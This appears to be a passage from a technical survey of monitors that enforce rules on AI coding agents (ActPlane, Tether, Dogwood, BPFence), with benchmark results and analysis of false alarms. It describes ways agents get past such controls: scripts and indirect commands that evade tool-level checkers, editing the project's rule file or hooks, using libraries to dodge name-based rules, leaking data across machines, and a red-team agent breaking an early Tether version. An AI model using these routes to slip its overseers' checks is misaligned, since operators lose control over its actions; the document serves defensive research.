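*ActPlane*, an open-source system from June 2026, uses eBPF programs to enforce this kind of rule in the Linux kernel, whatever tool or script the agent uses. Its developers began by studying what people actually ask of coding agents. They collected 2,116 statements from 64 repositories, classed 1,361 of them as policies for the agent to follow, and sorted the policies by what a checker would need in order to apply them:

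| What the checker needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement about meaning | 17% | Keep a polite tone |
| The contents of files | 38% | Follow the project's naming style |
| One system event | 29% | Never delete anything in the data folder |
| Several system events | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

A monitor at the system call boundary may be able to enforce the 607 policies in the last two rows, which are 45% of the total. A linter (a program that checks source code for style and common mistakes) suits rules about file contents better. Many of the policies concern good engineering practice rather than danger, so the shares could be quite different for a list of safety rules.

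The developers judged that even among the observable policies, 73.6% can't be applied without knowing something about the project or the current task. For instance, "Run the tests" doesn't name a command, and the right command differs between Go and Python projects. A security team that writes rules for a hundred projects won't know these details, but an agent working in the project will. ActPlane therefore lets agents write rules, which the kernel enforces.

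### Translating "run the tests before committing"

Whoever translates the instruction has to decide whose commits it covers, which command runs the tests, whether the tests have to pass, and whether a run from before the latest edit still counts.

Suppose the project is written in Python, keeps its code in a folder named `src` and runs its tests with a program called `pytest`. In ActPlane's language, the rule could look like this:

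```
source CODER = exec "claude"

rule tested-commits:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if CODER
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
           since write "src/**"
  because "Code changed since the last passing test run."
```

The `source` line determines which processes the rule covers. It labels any process that runs the program `claude`, and all processes that `claude` starts inherit the label, including those that run scripts the agent wrote. The target is the operation the rule restricts, which here is starting `git` with the argument `commit`.

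The effect, `block`, makes the kernel refuse the operation before it happens. A rule can instead use `kill`, which ends the process after the operation, or `notify`, which allows the operation and sends the agent a message.

The time condition begins at `unless`. It is met once `pytest` has finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and it lapses as soon as anything writes to a file in `src`. The `because` line is the explanation that the agent receives. Over a short stretch of work, the condition changes as follows:

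| Operation | Tests count as passed? |
|---|---|
| Agent edits `src/report.py` | No |
| `pytest` ends with code 1 | No |
| Agent edits `src/report.py` | No |
| `pytest` ends with code 0 | Yes |
| Agent edits `src/report.py` | No |
| Agent starts `git commit` | No, so the kernel blocks it |

As with the customer file, the monitor needs only one bit about the past. The rule is a safety property, so a monitor that blocks operations can enforce it.

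The translation is still imperfect. Many Python developers start `pytest` through the program `python`. The kernel then records `python` as the program, so the monitor would block a commit whose tests had passed. A successful run of a single test would also meet the condition, even if the other tests were never run. Both mistakes are in the rule, so they would occur even if the engine enforced it correctly.

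### Leaving the translation to a language model

An agent using GPT-5.5 translated all 607 observable policies. It read each policy, the repository and a description of the language. It had one chance to correct syntax errors and needed it for only two policies. The job took 34 minutes and cost about 3 cents per policy, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer's time.

A rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning. Two language-model agents cross-checked all the translations, and people reviewed 100 of them. Of the clauses in the translated rules, 5% use `kill`, 29% use `block` and 66% use `notify`, which advises the agent but doesn't stop anything.

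Other translators restrict what a model can write. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. An automatic check then returns any set of rules with syntax errors or contradictions to the model, which tries again. The check catches rules that nothing could satisfy, but it still passes consistent rules that are too narrow.

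*NOMOS* (2026) goes further and restricts the model to filling in a form. Each rule either forbids a call while a condition holds or requires a condition to be met before the call, and the model must choose that condition from 34 that engineers have already programmed. The agent can't meet a condition just by asserting that a user approved something. A closed list leaves less room for mistranslation, but NOMOS rules also name tools from a fixed list, so they can't cover a tool that the agent writes for itself.

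### Rules that an agent can add to but not remove

If agents can write rules, something has to stop them from rewriting the operator's. ActPlane gives each tree of processes a domain, the set of rules that applies to it. The operator's rules load before the agent starts. During the session, the agent may submit additional rules for itself and the processes it starts, but a checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule. If the operator's rules permit the traces in P and the agent's additions permit those in Q, the agent must stay within P ∩ Q, which contains nothing outside P.

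The commit rule has an exception, beginning at `unless`. If an agent could add its own definition of a passing test, it could use that exception to lift the block. The checker therefore also rejects additions that would satisfy an exception in a higher rule.

Whoever wrote a rule can still disable it within their own domain, so a rule the agent wrote for itself is closer to a reminder than a limit, though it does bind any sub-agents the agent starts. To set a real limit, an operator has to load the rule first.

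If an agent rewrites its own scaffold during a session, the rules still apply, because they are in the kernel and changing the engine requires administrator rights. But the agent could change the rules for the next session. ActPlane reads them from `actplane.yaml`, an ordinary file in the project, and its documentation presents agents that maintain their own rules as an advantage. An agent with permission to edit the project can edit that file too, perhaps only to tidy up a rule that keeps interrupting it. At the next start, the launcher would load the edited rules with the operator's authority. The operator should therefore keep the file where the agent can't write, or load a rule that blocks changes to it.

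In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model may propose how to treat each file on a list, but a person has to choose one of three settings for every entry. The settings let the agent use the file freely, bar it from the file, or let it read the file and then cut off its network access. The third setting suits `customers.csv`. The launcher holds the agent's process until the kernel has loaded all the choices, and if any step fails, the agent doesn't start. Three settings can't express a rule about tests and commits, and the person may still choose badly or leave a file off the list.

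### Replaying 190 traces

ActPlane's developers tested enforcement on 38 rules, 18 of which depend on several events, from 15 repositories. For each rule, an agent using GPT-5.5 produced five realistic stretches of coding work without knowing how any of the checkers worked. Two obeyed the rule, sometimes only narrowly, and the other three broke it. In the direct violation, the agent used an ordinary tool call. In the script violation, it wrote a script and then ran it, as with `publish`. In the hidden violation, a harmless-looking command caused the forbidden effect through a supporting file.

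The developers replayed each trace and gave the agent under test up to five more steps to respond. They counted a violation as handled if the checker caught it and the agent turned towards compliance. The three rival checkers work on tool calls. One is a language model that judges each call, another matches text patterns, and the third, FIDES, tracks how data moves between calls. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the rules for every checker that needed them.

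| Checker | Violations handled, of 114 | Permitted work left alone, of 76 | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A checker that did nothing would score 40% here, because it would allow all 76 permitted traces. The tool-level checkers scored only slightly higher.

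All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's lead comes mainly from the script and hidden traces, and the tool-level checkers caught almost nothing in the hidden ones. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026), which announces another tool-level checker, acknowledges the reason. Such a checker receives the tool call as the agent declares it, so it can read the command that starts a program but not the system calls the program then makes.

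A language model judged the outcomes behind these scores. In the main test, that model was Qwen3.6-27B, which also served as the agent under test and checked tool calls. People reviewed the doubtful cases and 50 random ones and agreed with the judge on all of them. A rerun with a DeepSeek model gave ActPlane 77.4% and ranked the systems in the same order. However, the marking was lenient, because the judge's instructions counted a violation as handled if the agent learned of it and might try to comply, even if it never finished the task.

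### What an explanation adds

ActPlane detected about the same share of violations whether it explained its refusals (77.2%) or not (75.4%). But when the agent received the reason for a refusal, 97.7% of detections led to compliance, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic error. An agent that reads "permission denied" may conclude that something is broken and look for another way to do the same thing. If it is told that the code has changed since the last passing test, it can run the tests.

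The comparison probably overstates the benefit of explanations. Without its message, a `notify` rule does nothing the agent can notice, and the judge had instructions to count an unnoticed report as a miss. That would also explain why false alarms fell from 18 to 1 when the developers turned explanations off. Explanations suit a cooperative agent, but an agent working against the rule would learn from them what the monitor checks.

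The agent gets the explanations through a hook in its own settings, a command that the host program runs after each tool call. If the agent could edit those settings and removed the hook, the kernel would keep blocking, but the agent would no longer learn why.

### Errors from translation

ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted traces, and in 17 of those cases the translated rule was too broad. Rules that were too narrow caused it to miss violations. The developers then showed the translating agent the evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to handle and let it revise each rule once. The new rules handled 26 of them, so the rule language could express what the original rules lacked. But the rerun used only the traces that had guided the revision, so it didn't test the revised rules on new violations or measure how much permitted work they would interrupt.

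The pattern was similar on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks that tempt or instruct an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking passwords or tampering with financial records. A model wrote rules for each task from its description alone. ActPlane stopped the harm in 78 (74%) of the 106 tasks in which an unprotected agent behaved unsafely. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that would have been safe anyway. The descriptions often named the dangerous file or command, so the model had an easier job than an operator who has to anticipate a danger that arises partway through a task. Some of the 28 failures involved harmful messages or file contents, which the rules weren't meant to cover. In others, the model had written a suitable rule, but the effect took place inside a service that ActPlane's hooks don't reach.

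The gains on ordinary coding work were modest. The developers tested ActPlane on 21 of the 217 tasks in OctoBench, a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions, choosing tasks with rules that a kernel can check. Scores rose by 9.9 points for the user's specific requests, 9.7 for implementation and testing, and only 2.8 for compliance, which enforcement might be expected to improve most.

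### Speed and coverage in outside tests

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to Linux kernel build time. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements.

Cui and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns in programs that do little besides open and read files. ActPlane slowed them by 33 to 61% in a virtual machine and by 137 to 179% on a physical one, while ContractWarden slowed them by 12 to 13% and 36 to 62%, respectively. The two sets of figures are compatible, because the effect of a slower file open depends on the workload. In the developers' own measurements, 100 rules raised the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, or about 23 times as long. That delay hardly matters to an agent that waits several seconds for each of its model's replies, but it does matter in work that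 opens millions of files.

Cui and colleagues also checked ActPlane against 19 security properties, running each test once. It passed nine, failed three and gave partial or incomparable results on the rest. They drew up the list for their own system, so it isn't a neutral ranking. ActPlane had no check at the moment of sending, so a process that opened its connection before reading the customer file could still send data over that connection afterwards.

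In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) compared monitors' records with the observations of an independent sensor in the kernel. Of 15 actions by an agent, the monitor ActPlane checked and allowed six, stopped one and missed eight, including all seven calls to tool servers and one type of network message. A monitor in the kernel could in principle check these operations, but version 0.1.8 of ActPlane had no hooks for them. Toyoda and colleagues measured only coverage, so their result doesn't show whether ActPlane's seven decisions were good.

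They also found that ActPlane's programs loaded on one version of the Linux kernel but not on two others. Linux keeps its system calls stable for ordinary programs, but a monitor also depends on the kernel's internals, so after a kernel update an operator has to confirm that the monitor still loads before starting the agent.

### Rules on names and rules on effects

The commit rule runs in the kernel, out of the agent's reach, but it still depends on a name because it restricts only the program `git`. An agent might build a tool with Dulwich, an ordinary Python library that works on Git repositories without calling that program, simply because it is already writing in Python. The rule wouldn't apply to commits made through that tool, even though a monitor with complete mediation would observe every file the tool writes. Matching program names therefore has the same problem as matching tool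 names, one level lower.

Rules like this are common. In the 607 translated policies, 60% of the targeted operations are program starts and 37% are file writes. Lists of forbidden shell commands have the same weakness. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 such lists and found that 69.0 to 98.6% didn't fully block the operation they were aimed at, because they match a command's text rather than its effect.

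*Summiting the Pyramid*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's method for judging how easily an attacker can avoid a detection rule, rates what the rule matches separately from where it gets its data. Kernel data is the best source, but a program's file name has the lowest of five ratings for what to match, since anyone can rename a file. A rule that requires both a file name and certain arguments gets the lower of their two ratings. The method assumes an attacker who changes names on purpose, whereas an agent that builds tools changes them in the course of ordinary work.

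A rule on the effect of a commit lasts longer. A commit normally moves a branch, the named pointer to the latest version of the code. In Git's current default format, each branch can have its own file under `.git/refs/heads`. A rule that blocks writes to that folder until the tests pass covers `git`, Dulwich and any script the agent may write later. It is less precise, because it also blocks other operations that move branches, such as bringing in a colleague's changes.

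Even this rule depends on where Git's developers chose to store branches, and they plan to change that. In *BreakingChanges*, their list of planned incompatible changes, they announced that new repositories will by default use a format called reftable, which doesn't use file paths to record branch names. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), the release with these changes, Git 3.0, is due in spring 2027. Git can already use either format, and GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026) describes work to make the storage of the code itself replaceable too. In a repository with the new format, the rule on `.git/refs/heads` would match nothing and produce no error message. A rule on all writes inside `.git` would still work after the change, but it would also block much of Git's routine housekeeping.

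The customer-file rule is more robust because it names no program. Its source is the file and its target is a connection to an outside address, so it applies to `upload_file`, `publish` and any program that replaces them. The only name it still depends on is the file's path. ContractWarden removes that dependence by looking up the file once and then recognising it by the kernel's identifier, which stays the same when someone renames the file.

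For commits, an engineer may do better to ask why untested code matters. If the danger is that it reaches other people, the code-hosting service can run the tests itself and refuse to merge anything that fails. That rule doesn't depend on which program made the commit or how Git stores its branches.

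## Harm built from steps that are each allowed

A command-line agent runs three commands. The first uploads a harmless status report, `report.txt`, to GitHub. The second copies `servers.csv`, a confidential inventory, over the report. The third uploads `report.txt` again.

The two upload commands are identical and break down into the same operations: open the report, read it, connect to the host and send. The agent has permission to upload reports and to copy files on its own machine, so the harm comes only from the order of the steps. A monitor that judges each operation alone has to treat both uploads the same way, because telling them apart requires a record of the copy.

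*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a monitor of the same name, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. The one-bit monitor for the customer file would also stop the last upload, because it blocks every send after a read of the protected file. But it would then block all other uploads, including reports unrelated to the inventory. Tether keeps a separate record for each file, so it can be more selective.

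### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data sources and carries them to everything the data may have reached. ActPlane's rules use simple labels of this kind. Tether orders its labels, and its test policy has four confidentiality levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. When data from two sources is combined, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. For levels in a single line, the join is the higher one, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive.

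A second scale, from Trusted to Untrusted, describes where data came from. When data is combined, Tether takes the more restrictive label on each scale separately. A file that combines confidential company data with text from an unknown website is therefore both Sensitive and Untrusted, although neither source had both labels.

Tether stores a label σ(f) for each file f. It also stores a label T for the agent, covering everything that has entered the language model's context, the text the model works from. Its main actions affect the labels as follows:

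```
read f          T    ← T ⊔ σ(f)
write f         σ(f) ← σ(f) ⊔ T
copy f to g     σ(g) ← σ(f) ⊔ label of g's folder
upload f        no change
```

Suppose `servers.csv` starts as Sensitive, everything else starts as Public, and the rule allows uploads of Public files only. The three commands then go like this:

| Command | Label of `report.txt` before | Decision | Label of `report.txt` after |
|---|---|---|---|
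| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy `servers.csv` over it | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Block | Sensitive |

If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy gets the same label, so one rule covers chains of any length. The agent can still copy a public template to a new file and upload it. If it copies the template over `report.txt`, the report correctly becomes Public again because the confidential contents are gone.

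The agent's label T stays Public because none of the commands prints the inventory for the model to read. If the agent does print it, T becomes Sensitive and cannot be lowered during the run, and every file the agent writes from then on gets at least that label. The full policy also checks T before each upload, so the agent can no longer send even a public template to an outside host. An agent that only counts the rows in `customers.csv` is as restricted as it was under the one-bit monitor, because the count appears in its terminal output and raises T to Sensitive.

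T is so blunt because nobody can yet follow individual pieces of data through a language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only safe assumption is that a model's output has the labels of all its inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive, and describes a remedy in which a quarantined model reads the untrusted material while the planning model handles it only through variables, without reading the contents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. A row count would then have a weaker label than a list of names, but the monitor would depend on the accuracy of the measurement.

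### Running each command in a disposable copy

Tether runs every command where it can still discard the effects:

1. The agent proposes a command, and Tether starts it in a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, and a proxy on the same machine holds each outgoing network request.
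3. Tether translates the recorded calls and requests into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 types: six for files, four for the network and one for gaining administrator rights.
4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether copies the changes from the layer to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The translation depends on which files a process has read before it writes. Tether records a write if the process has read no files, a copy if it has read one, and a concatenation if it has read several. The result of a concatenation gets the join of all the source files' labels. If the process prints to the terminal, Tether records a read by the agent for each file the process has opened and read.

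When `publish` bundles `sales.csv` and `customers.csv`, Tether infers a concatenation, and `bundle.zip` gets the label of `customers.csv`. The label depends only on what the process read, so compression doesn't change it, though compression could defeat the text matching in Kairos.

Tether decides whether to allow a request before forwarding it, so the command gets the real reply instead of a stand-in like the ones Kairos uses. But Tether can't take back a forwarded request if the same command later attempts something forbidden. Discarding the layer undoes only the changes to files.

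Tether is still a prototype. It decrypts traffic only for the simulated services in its tests, so using it with real services would require a proxy trusted to decrypt their traffic. The tracing program also slowed the experiments considerably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster method such as eBPF.

### What Lean proves and what rests on tests

The monitor and its policy language are written in Lean, the program that David and colleagues also used to check their theorem. Sistla and colleagues proved several general facts about the language, including that a permissive rule can never override another rule's refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves every label unchanged.

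They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy used in the tests. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context in a run that starts without any. Another is that Sensitive data reaches only the local machine and approved services. These guarantees hold for sequences of allowed actions of any length. A language model writes the proofs, and Lean rejects any proof that contains an error. If a guarantee is false, the model can look for a sequence of actions that breaks it, to show the engineer where the rules need work.

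The proofs concern abstract actions, so they apply to a real command only if Tether has translated the command's system calls correctly. No proof covers that translation. If the translation misses a copy, the copied file keeps a label that is too low, and the monitor may allow an upload that the policy forbids. David and colleagues left the same gap between their theorem and a working monitor.

Sistla and colleagues tested the translation in two ways. In the first, they randomly generated chains of file operations whose correct labels they already knew. A test program carried out each chain using randomly chosen operating system features, and they compared Tether's decisions and final labels with the correct ones.

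In the other test, a Gemini 3.8 Flash agent tried to get past the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. Each success revealed a specific bug that the researchers could fix, which is an advantage over adjusting a model's instructions. But the researchers used the same tests to guide repairs and to measure the final version. A second model also discarded any attempt that used something outside Tether's intended coverage, so the tests provide little evidence about those routes.

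### Results on recorded runs

In the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs by coding agents, both benign and hostile, from two collections. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each command before it runs. They tested Auto Mode using Claude Sonnet 5, both with the default rules and with Tether's policy in the model's instructions.

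| Monitor | Hostile runs blocked, of 344 | Benign runs wrongly stopped, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, much as the tool-level checkers did in ActPlane's tests. Its verdict on the same run could also change when the researchers repeated the test. Even when given the policy, the model sometimes allowed requests to hosts that weren't on the permitted list.

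The comparison of false alarms is less clear. Half of the default Auto Mode's false alarms came from the smaller collection, where it stopped 35.3% of benign runs and Tether stopped 2.3%. On the larger collection, with 1,372 of the 1,590 benign runs, Auto Mode stopped 5.7% and Tether 5.0%. Auto Mode stopped only 1.7% of the benign runs there when its instructions included Tether's policy. An operator who cared mainly about interruptions might prefer Auto Mode with that policy for similar work.

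A perfect score on 344 runs is also compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 0.9%, even if the runs were independent. Tether's policy also had an advantage because the researchers used a language model to refine it on benchmark runs until it met the seven guarantees without blocking too much benign work. They set each task's permitted files and hosts from the description of the legitimate work, not from information about the attacks. Still, the 4.7% doesn't measure how often a policy would interrupt work it wasn't tuned on.

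Since the runs were recordings, the agent couldn't respond to a block. A live agent might find a permitted way to finish its task, or it might try something worse. In Ray's experiments, some attacks succeeded only when the gate was on, which is a reason to test Tether with live agents too.

### Which runs the score leaves out

The 344 hostile runs are those "in scope", meaning that every action ran in the foreground, could be traced by Tether, and fit one of the 11 abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that depended on services they couldn't simulate or that they couldn't replay to the end. They also left out runs with background processes or database queries, whose data flows Tether doesn't yet follow, and attacks that consist entirely of harmful content in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

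Sistla and colleagues report that no formal monitor could handle 28.2% of the runs in the smaller collection and 22.1% in the larger, because those runs require someone or something to inspect content. They don't give the number of runs behind either percentage. Each could be a share of a whole collection or only of the runs under discussion, which the researchers could replay but had left out of the main test. It is also unclear how many of the runs were hostile. The percentages therefore can't be combined with the 344 successes to estimate what share of all attacks Tether would stop.

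The researchers wrote a stricter policy for background processes and databases that either blocks the operation or asks the user to approve it. It intercepted a further 36.3% of runs in the smaller collection and 71.5% in the larger, again reported without counts. The policy stops data flows that Tether can't follow, but it also stops legitimate uses. Most applications need a database, so an agent maintaining an application would have to keep asking for approval.

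### Flows that may not have happened

System calls show that a process read one file and then wrote another, but not whether anything from the first file ended up in the second. No method can work this out exactly for every program, so Tether assumes a flow whenever one is possible. If the tracing is complete, this misses no flows, but it causes false alarms.

For example, an agent might run a recursive search for a function's name across every file on the machine. The search program reads all the files, including one that contains passwords, but prints only the matching lines. Tether records the read of the password file, treats the passwords as possibly exposed to the agent, and blocks further actions. In almost every case, the agent has learned only that the function's name doesn't appear in that file.

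Reads of this sort caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. Another 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't called for, often while the agent was installing a package. The other seven came from requests to hosts that the task hadn't listed. Sistla and colleagues think Tether applied the policy correctly when it refused these 57 edits and requests, and suggest that it could ask the user in such cases. They consider the search problem a fundamental limitation of monitoring through system calls.

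An engineer can make labels spread less often by hiding files that the agent never needs. If a Landlock policy makes the password file unreadable, the search gets an error for that file and moves on, so its label doesn't spread. This doesn't help with files like `customers.csv` that the agent needs for part of its work.

Designers also choose how much to over-approximate, which means restricting some harmless actions along with harmful ones. When a process banned from network access opens a file for writing, ContractWarden, the kernel monitor by Cui and colleagues, passes the ban to the file, even if the process writes nothing. Any other process that opens the file for reading then gets the ban too. The ban lasts as long as the process or file does, even if the operator later removes the rule that caused it, and an ordinary task can't lift it. The system behaved as designed in all 570 test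 runs, which covered 19 properties, but the tests didn't measure how often the spreading ban would interrupt normal work.

In Agent-Warden, a tracing system from the same group, Cui and colleagues mark a parent process as influenced by its child when the child finishes, even if no data passed between them. ContractWarden doesn't do this. The difference makes sense, because an unnecessary link in a tracing record wastes a little of an investigator's time, while in an enforcement system it can cut a working agent off from the network.

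### One hostile run in 10,000

A false alarm rate of 4.7% looks low beside a perfect detection rate, but hostile runs are probably rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is hostile. Tether blocks that run, and it also stops 4.7% of the other 9,999, which is about 470. The chance that any given alarm is genuine follows from Bayes' theorem:

```
              0.0001 × 1
─────────────────────────────────────  ≈  0.002
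0.0001 × 1  +  0.9999 × 0.047
```

About one alarm in 470 is real. The same calculation gives about one in 1,060 for Auto Mode with its default rules, and about one in 390 with Tether's policy. Nearly all the alarms come from benign runs, so the monitor that misses a tenth of attacks has a slightly larger share of real alarms than the one that misses none.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Axelsson's next example is a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if a detector catches both, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand produces about 100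 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of the alarms are real. Citing studies of industrial plants, he argues that operators lose faith in a device well before false alarms become that common, perhaps when half its alarms are false.

For half of Tether's alarms to be genuine in the example, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about one run in 10,000. Counting only the 17 alarms from unnecessary reads brings the rate down to 1.1%, which still means about 107 false alarms for each true one. Showing with reasonable confidence that a monitor had reached one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 benign runs without a false alarm, and this evaluation had 1,590.

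The result depends heavily on the assumption that one run in 10,000 is hostile. If the rate is one in 100, as it might be for an agent that reads a lot of material from strangers, there are fewer than five false alarms for each true one.

In Axelsson's network, an alarm is useful only if a person believes it and acts. Tether blocks the hostile run whether or not anyone reads the alarm, so a low proportion of genuine alarms doesn't by itself let attacks through. However, Tether also interrupts roughly one benign run in 21. False alarms can still lead to missed attacks if the operator replaces blocks with approval requests, which users will learn to accept, or loosens the policy to stop the complaints.

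### Rules over a record of events

A monitor can also track past events without attaching labels to data. Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon Web Services released in August 2026, works this way. Its rules can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls and their results, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). They can check whether something happened within a given period, how often it happened, or the total of a series of amounts. In an example from AWS, a rule allows an agent to sell shares only if someone approved a matching sale within the past hour.

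Permitted steps can also add up to more than a cumulative limit allows, and confidentiality labels can't express such limits. Suppose an agent may transfer up to $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request is checked. A rule that adds up requests blocks the third. InfoQ reports that the two versions of the rule differ by a single word. Agents often make several tool calls at once, so engineers have to test such rules with simultaneous requests.

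Event records are less suitable for tracking data. A Dogwood rule can forbid the upload of a file that the agent copied from `servers.csv`, but if the agent copied it through a temporary file, the engineer needs another rule that links the two copies. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with m ways of copying, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three ways of copying and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns, none of which covers a chain of five. A broader rule could forbid the upload of anything written after the agent read `servers.csv`, but it would also block the copy of the public template.

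Dogwood's rules also refer to one action for each tool on a published list. A script the agent writes for itself appears in the record only as a shell command, so the record has the same weakness as every other check on tool names.

### Automata compiled into the kernel

A monitor can also record events at the system call boundary. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFence, which turns rules about sequences of events into automata that run inside the Linux kernel. One rule covers a process that reads a login key, then connects to another machine, then starts a program. Legitimate software does each of these things, so the monitor allows the first two steps and sets a bit after each. If both bits are set when the process tries to start a program, the kernel kills the process before the program runs.

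BPFence also checks whether the kernel can enforce a rule before loading it. The compiler sorts violations into those the kernel can prevent, those it can only observe, and missed deadlines. It rejects any rule that requires the kernel to block something it can only observe. This applies the distinction Basin and colleagues drew.

Galletta proves that the automaton reports a violation only when the rule as written has been broken, and that it catches every violation if all relevant events reach it and some event arrives after each deadline. The proofs cover the automaton, not the eBPF code produced from it, and Galletta leaves machine-checking the proofs to future work. False alarms are judged against the rule as written, so if a rule forbids all connections after a sensitive read, blocking a harmless connection counts as correct.

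The automata are fast. Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor. A policy with one clause added 240 nanoseconds, and one with 20 clauses added 295. On a web server, a realistic policy reduced the number of requests per second by 5.5%. Galletta tested seven policies, each with one program that imitated an attack and one that did similar but legitimate work, and the monitor handled all 14 correctly. These tests show that the policies work as intended but can't establish a false alarm rate. The threat model also assumes that attackers don't try to get around rules they know about.

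BPFence keeps its bits for each process or container, while Tether keeps a label for each file. This matters for the three commands, because the copy and the upload run as separate processes. Suppose a BPFence rule forbids connections to outside hosts after a read of `servers.csv`:

| What the monitor remembers | Upload of the report after the copy | Later upload of a public template |
|---|---|---|
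| One bit for each process | Allowed | Allowed |
| One bit for the whole container | Blocked | Blocked |
| A label for each file | Blocked | Allowed |

If the rule keeps one bit per process to record whether that process has read `servers.csv`, it misses the leak, because one process copies the file and another uploads the copy. BPFence passes a process's history to the processes it starts, but neither of these started the other. If the rule keeps one bit for the whole container, it blocks the leak but also blocks every later connection from the container. Galletta leaves data-flow tracking to future work. For now, BPFence suits rules about the order of a program's actions, and Tether suits rules about where data goes.

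### Histories kept in separate places

Both monitors miss information carried by timing. How long a program runs, or when it makes a permitted request, can depend on confidential data, and neither system labels timing. Galletta puts such side channels outside the threat model. Sistla and colleagues accept that Tether can't guarantee noninterference, because noninterference is a property of sets of traces.

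Neither monitor combines records from different machines. Suppose one agent may read `customers.csv` and save summaries in the company's internal document store, while another, on a different machine, may read the store and publish reports. If a summary contains customer names, the second agent can publish them. The monitor on the first machine allows the save because the store is an approved service, and the monitor on the second has no record that anyone read the customer file. Each trace complies with the rules for its machine, so the violation can be detected only by combining the two.

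Under Tether's rules, sending data to a service doesn't change the service's label. An operator can close the gap in this example by giving the document store a label at least as strict as anything an agent might save there. But then every agent that reads the store becomes Sensitive, including the one whose job is to publish.

A more precise solution is to pass labels along with messages. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system for groups of agents that copies labels whenever an agent sends something to another or retrieves stored material. A label stays in place until the data meets an explicit release rule, and an explanation written by a model can't remove it. This works only if every agent in the group runs under the same system, which is hard to arrange when some of them belong to other companies. Sistla and colleagues list support for agents that start other agents as future work for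 Tether, and Galletta lists enforcement across a cluster of containers as future work. Rules for several agents are also a planned feature of Dogwood.

Limits on totals are easier to enforce than rules about data flows. If two agents each have a $5,000 limit and each transfers $4,000, neither agent's monitor blocks the transfer, although the company may have meant the limit to cover both. The bank receives both requests, so it can keep one total for the account and refuse the second transfer, whichever agent or machine it comes from.

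## What low-level records do not show about intent

A company's web application logs users out after a set number of hours. The limit is one line in `src/settings.py`, a file that a coding agent may edit. On Monday the line reads `SESSION_HOURS = 99`, a typing error, and the agent corrects it to 12. On Tuesday another agent changes 12 to 99, so that a stolen login stays usable for four days. Both runs produce this trace:

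```
open(src/settings.py, read)     read(2140 bytes)
open(src/settings.py, write)    write(2140 bytes)
exec(pytest)                    exit 0
```

The tests pass both times because none of them checks the limit. Any rule based on these operations that allows Monday's repair also allows Tuesday's sabotage. The semantic gap is the difference between what an action means to people and what its low-level operations show, and here it hides three things.

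Low-level records do not show what the content means. A monitor could copy the 2,140 bytes, but it would still need to know that the number counts hours and that a longer session is riskier. More than half of the written policies collected for ActPlane depend on file contents or on a judgement about meaning. Incoming data has the same problem. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hostile instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data, so it breaks no rule about system calls.

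The trace also does not show whether the user authorised the change. If the user asked for 99-hour sessions during a trade fair, Tuesday's edit simply carried out that request. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the file that lists a machine's scheduled jobs, where whether a write is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it.

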